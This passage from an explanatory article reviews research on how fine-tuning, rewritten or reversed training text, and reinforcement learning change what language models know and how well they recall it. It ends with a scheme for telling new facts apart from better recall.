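To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the probes' accuracy in predicting the employer stayed at about 2% until just before the employer's name, then jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, a probe could predict the employer from the name alone.

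This could explain some of the recall failures in WikiProfile. The completion task supplies the text that came before the fact in training, but a plain question doesn't.

Varying the wording improved recall without adding facts, since all the biographies of a person contain the same six. Mixing questions into the first stage of training also helped. When the model learned the biographies together with questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

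A real model is unlikely to fail this completely. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varying the biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for the rest, and the internet has plenty of varied text about famous people. They also cite later work that confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama 7B.

### Rewriting the training text

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of varied wording, using real facts. They took 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a source page on Wikipedia and trained Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of text made from those pages, using about 4 billion words of each kind.

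| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| The original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a page, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then writes new text using each of them. A model trained on this text answered questions from memory about as well as the original model did with the page in its prompt (65.9%).

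Lin and colleagues suggest that variety explains the gap, because the Active Reading text was the least repetitive. They didn't test variety on its own, but the ranking fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Coverage can't explain the gap, because the generated questions covered the answers slightly better than the Active Reading text did.

The 66.3% comes from training on pages chosen because they contained the answers. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers added other Wikipedia pages, and recovered when they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3% and close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, its score rose only from 64.3%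 to 68.5%.

These gains probably come from both learning new facts and better recall of stored ones. Llama's earlier training data almost certainly included the Wikipedia pages, but small models in WikiProfile did not encode many such facts. Running the completion task on the original Llama would show which facts it had already encoded.

### Training on reversed text

Paraphrases don't fix the reversal curse if they all mention two names in the same order. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. If a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth names him before his mother, the reversed copy names her first. Reversing the order of all the words also scrambles the names, so the versions of the method that worked better kept names intact or reversed the order of random chunks of text.

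Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on statements about invented people, with the name first. After ordinary training, the model couldn't name anyone from a description, but training on text with its chunks in reverse order raised its accuracy to 99%. When the statements gave the description first, the model was tested on recalling the description from the name, and the same method raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%.

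The effect on real facts was smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models and asked them to name a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent. With ten tries, a model trained on ordinary text succeeded 3.9% of the time. A model trained on the same number of tokens, half of them from reversed copies of the text, succeeded 10.4% of the time, even though only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact and the rest had every word in reverse order. The second model's average on standard tests was about two points lower.

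Training on reversed text also leaves models dependent on seeing several details together. On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, models trained this way still couldn't name a person from a birth date alone. The name comes at the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the details together.

Reversed text contains no new facts, but if models store the two directions of a fact separately, training on it adds the missing direction. One way to check is to take the model from before this training and give it a passage that mentions a celebrity's parent first and stops before the celebrity's name. If the model can't complete the passage, it probably hadn't stored the link from parent to celebrity.

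### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also make recall worse. The people or models that write the training answers often include facts the trained model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such facts on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They first sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers. They used ten prompts per question, each with different worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 from each prompt.

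| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. When half the training facts were unknown, the model learned the known ones quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell to 38.8% by the 50th pass through the data. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at the peak but prevented most of the later decline, so the unknown facts did harm only once the model had learned them.

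A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / training facts) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / training facts)

If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training set, but by less.

Training only on maybe-known facts worked better than training only on highly known ones, with a peak accuracy of 43.6% compared with 40.5%. Most of the gain was on maybe-known facts outside the training set, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. The model had therefore become better at recalling what it already stored.

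Gekhman and colleagues advise developers to stop training early or remove unknown facts from the training data. They also tried replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of all questions. Right answers therefore fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all questions and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%, so the gain came from declining to answer, with no sign of better recall.

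The model may have encoded some of the "unknown" facts but be unable to recall them. Training on those facts might do less harm than training on facts it hasn't encoded, and a developer could use the completion task to compare the two.

### How new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, mainly Qwen2.5 1.5B, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and set aside other highly known facts to measure forgetting.

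| Weights trained | New facts learned | Set-aside facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Feed-forward layers process each token separately, unlike attention layers. Training only the attention layers taught the model the right answer format but not the new facts, and the model forgot very little.

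For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. As training continued on all the facts, they penalised the model for moving its next-token distribution away from the copy's:

loss = prediction error + λ · difference from the copy's distribution

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on the set-aside facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

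Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instruction-tuning examples. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% after standard training, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The model could not have learned the held-out facts from this data, so the two increases suggest better recall, or simply better answer formatting.

New facts are unlikely to cause forgetting by using up storage. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, estimates that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, or 3 billion bits for this Qwen model. Storing the country of each of a million places, with 200 possible countries, takes less than 8 million bits, not counting the names.

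Kaplan and colleagues tested this with up to a million invented places. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million city-like names, but by at most 4 points after it learned a million codes. With 10,000 places, names that mixed the two styles caused more forgetting than codes but less than city-like names.

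They explain this as interference between similar names. In a simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by:

change in score = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets denote a measure of how much two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and η is the learning rate. The two k's are the internal representations of the new and old names, u_y and u_a are the output directions for y and the new fact's answer, and ū is the average direction of the model's predicted answers. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar representations, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan.

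A rival explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the information. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this should happen with codes as well as names. But a model could learn to guess about strings that look like codes without changing how it answers questions about real cities. The rival explanation also fits better with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that errors spread to unrelated types of question. The two effects may well occur together.

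Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall of the old facts without erasing them from the model. The completion task would show which of them the model still stores.

### Rewarding right answers

In preference training for factuality, which Tian and colleagues tried in 2023, the developer samples several replies to a prompt from the model, ranks them by the share of their claims that seem accurate, and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This can make a stored fact easier to recall, but it is a poor way to add a missing one. A reply may also rank higher because it leaves out doubtful claims. Measuring both the number and the share of correct claims in each reply would show whether the model recalls more or has become more cautious.

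A developer can directly reward right answers to short questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first checked whether reasoning models had room to improve. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions, though only the TriviaQA gain was statistically significant. Across four models, the average gain was 0.8 points.

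Ma and Hewitt conclude that models don't reason as well as they could about stored facts. Their evidence is that the same instruction didn't help with mathematics. It didn't help the three open models, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points on mathematics, slightly more than on either set of factual questions.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies to each question, each with its own reasoning. A reply earned 1 point if its final answer exactly matched a reference answer, 0.5 if it contained one, and 0 otherwise, with a 0.1-point penalty for the wrong format. The training algorithm compared each reply's reward r_k with the average of the group:

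A_k = r_k − (r_1 + … + r_8) / 8

It made replies with a positive A_k more probable and those with a negative A_k less probable. If two replies match the correct answer exactly and six are wrong, the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong but in the correct format, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. So this method mostly strengthens answers that the model already sometimes gives.

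The table shows results before and after training. For the lenient score, another model extracted the single answer from each reply, and that answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

| Test | Exact match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
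| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 71.5% → 74.5% | Not used |

Much of the gain in exact matches came from shorter, cleaner answers. On TriviaQA, exact matches rose by 27.1 points, but the lenient score rose by only 9.9. On SimpleQA, the lenient score rose by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, so the method did little to improve answers about obscure facts.

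Fine-tuning the model on its own correct replies raised the lenient TriviaQA score to 63.8%, but reinforcement learning did better. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, without reasoning, at most 26.3% of replies contained a right answer, compared with 45.2% on the lenient score for the original model with reasoning turned off. Learning unknown facts may have contributed to this drop, but its size could also mean that the training set-up was poor.

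The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA, up from 94. When Ma and Hewitt read examples, they often found that the right answer appeared earlier. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. The training also raised accuracy on mathematics from 80.9% to 83.9%, so some of its effect wasn't specific to factual recall.

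The gains under lenient grading probably come partly from better recall, but the model could also have become more willing to answer. The reward treats "I don't know" like any wrong answer, so the model can only gain by guessing, and Ma and Hewitt don't report how often it declined. Making both versions of the model guess on every question would remove any difference in willingness to answer.

### Measuring what the training changed

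A developer can test a model on the same facts before and after training, asking about them in three ways. The table shows the changes to expect.

| Effect of training | Completion task | Plain questions, told to guess | Plain questions, allowed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds facts | Score rises | Score rises | More right answers |
| Improves recall | Little change | Score rises | More right answers |
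| Makes the model more willing to answer | Little change | Little change | Fewer refusals, more right and wrong answers |

To test whether training added facts, the questions have to cover facts in the training text. To test whether it improved recall in general, they should cover facts that were not in that text, as the questions used by Gekhman and colleagues did. The grader should accept any correct wording, or better formatting will look like better recall. The test should also include a few hundred facts that the model reliably gave before training, because the average can improve even if the model loses some of them.
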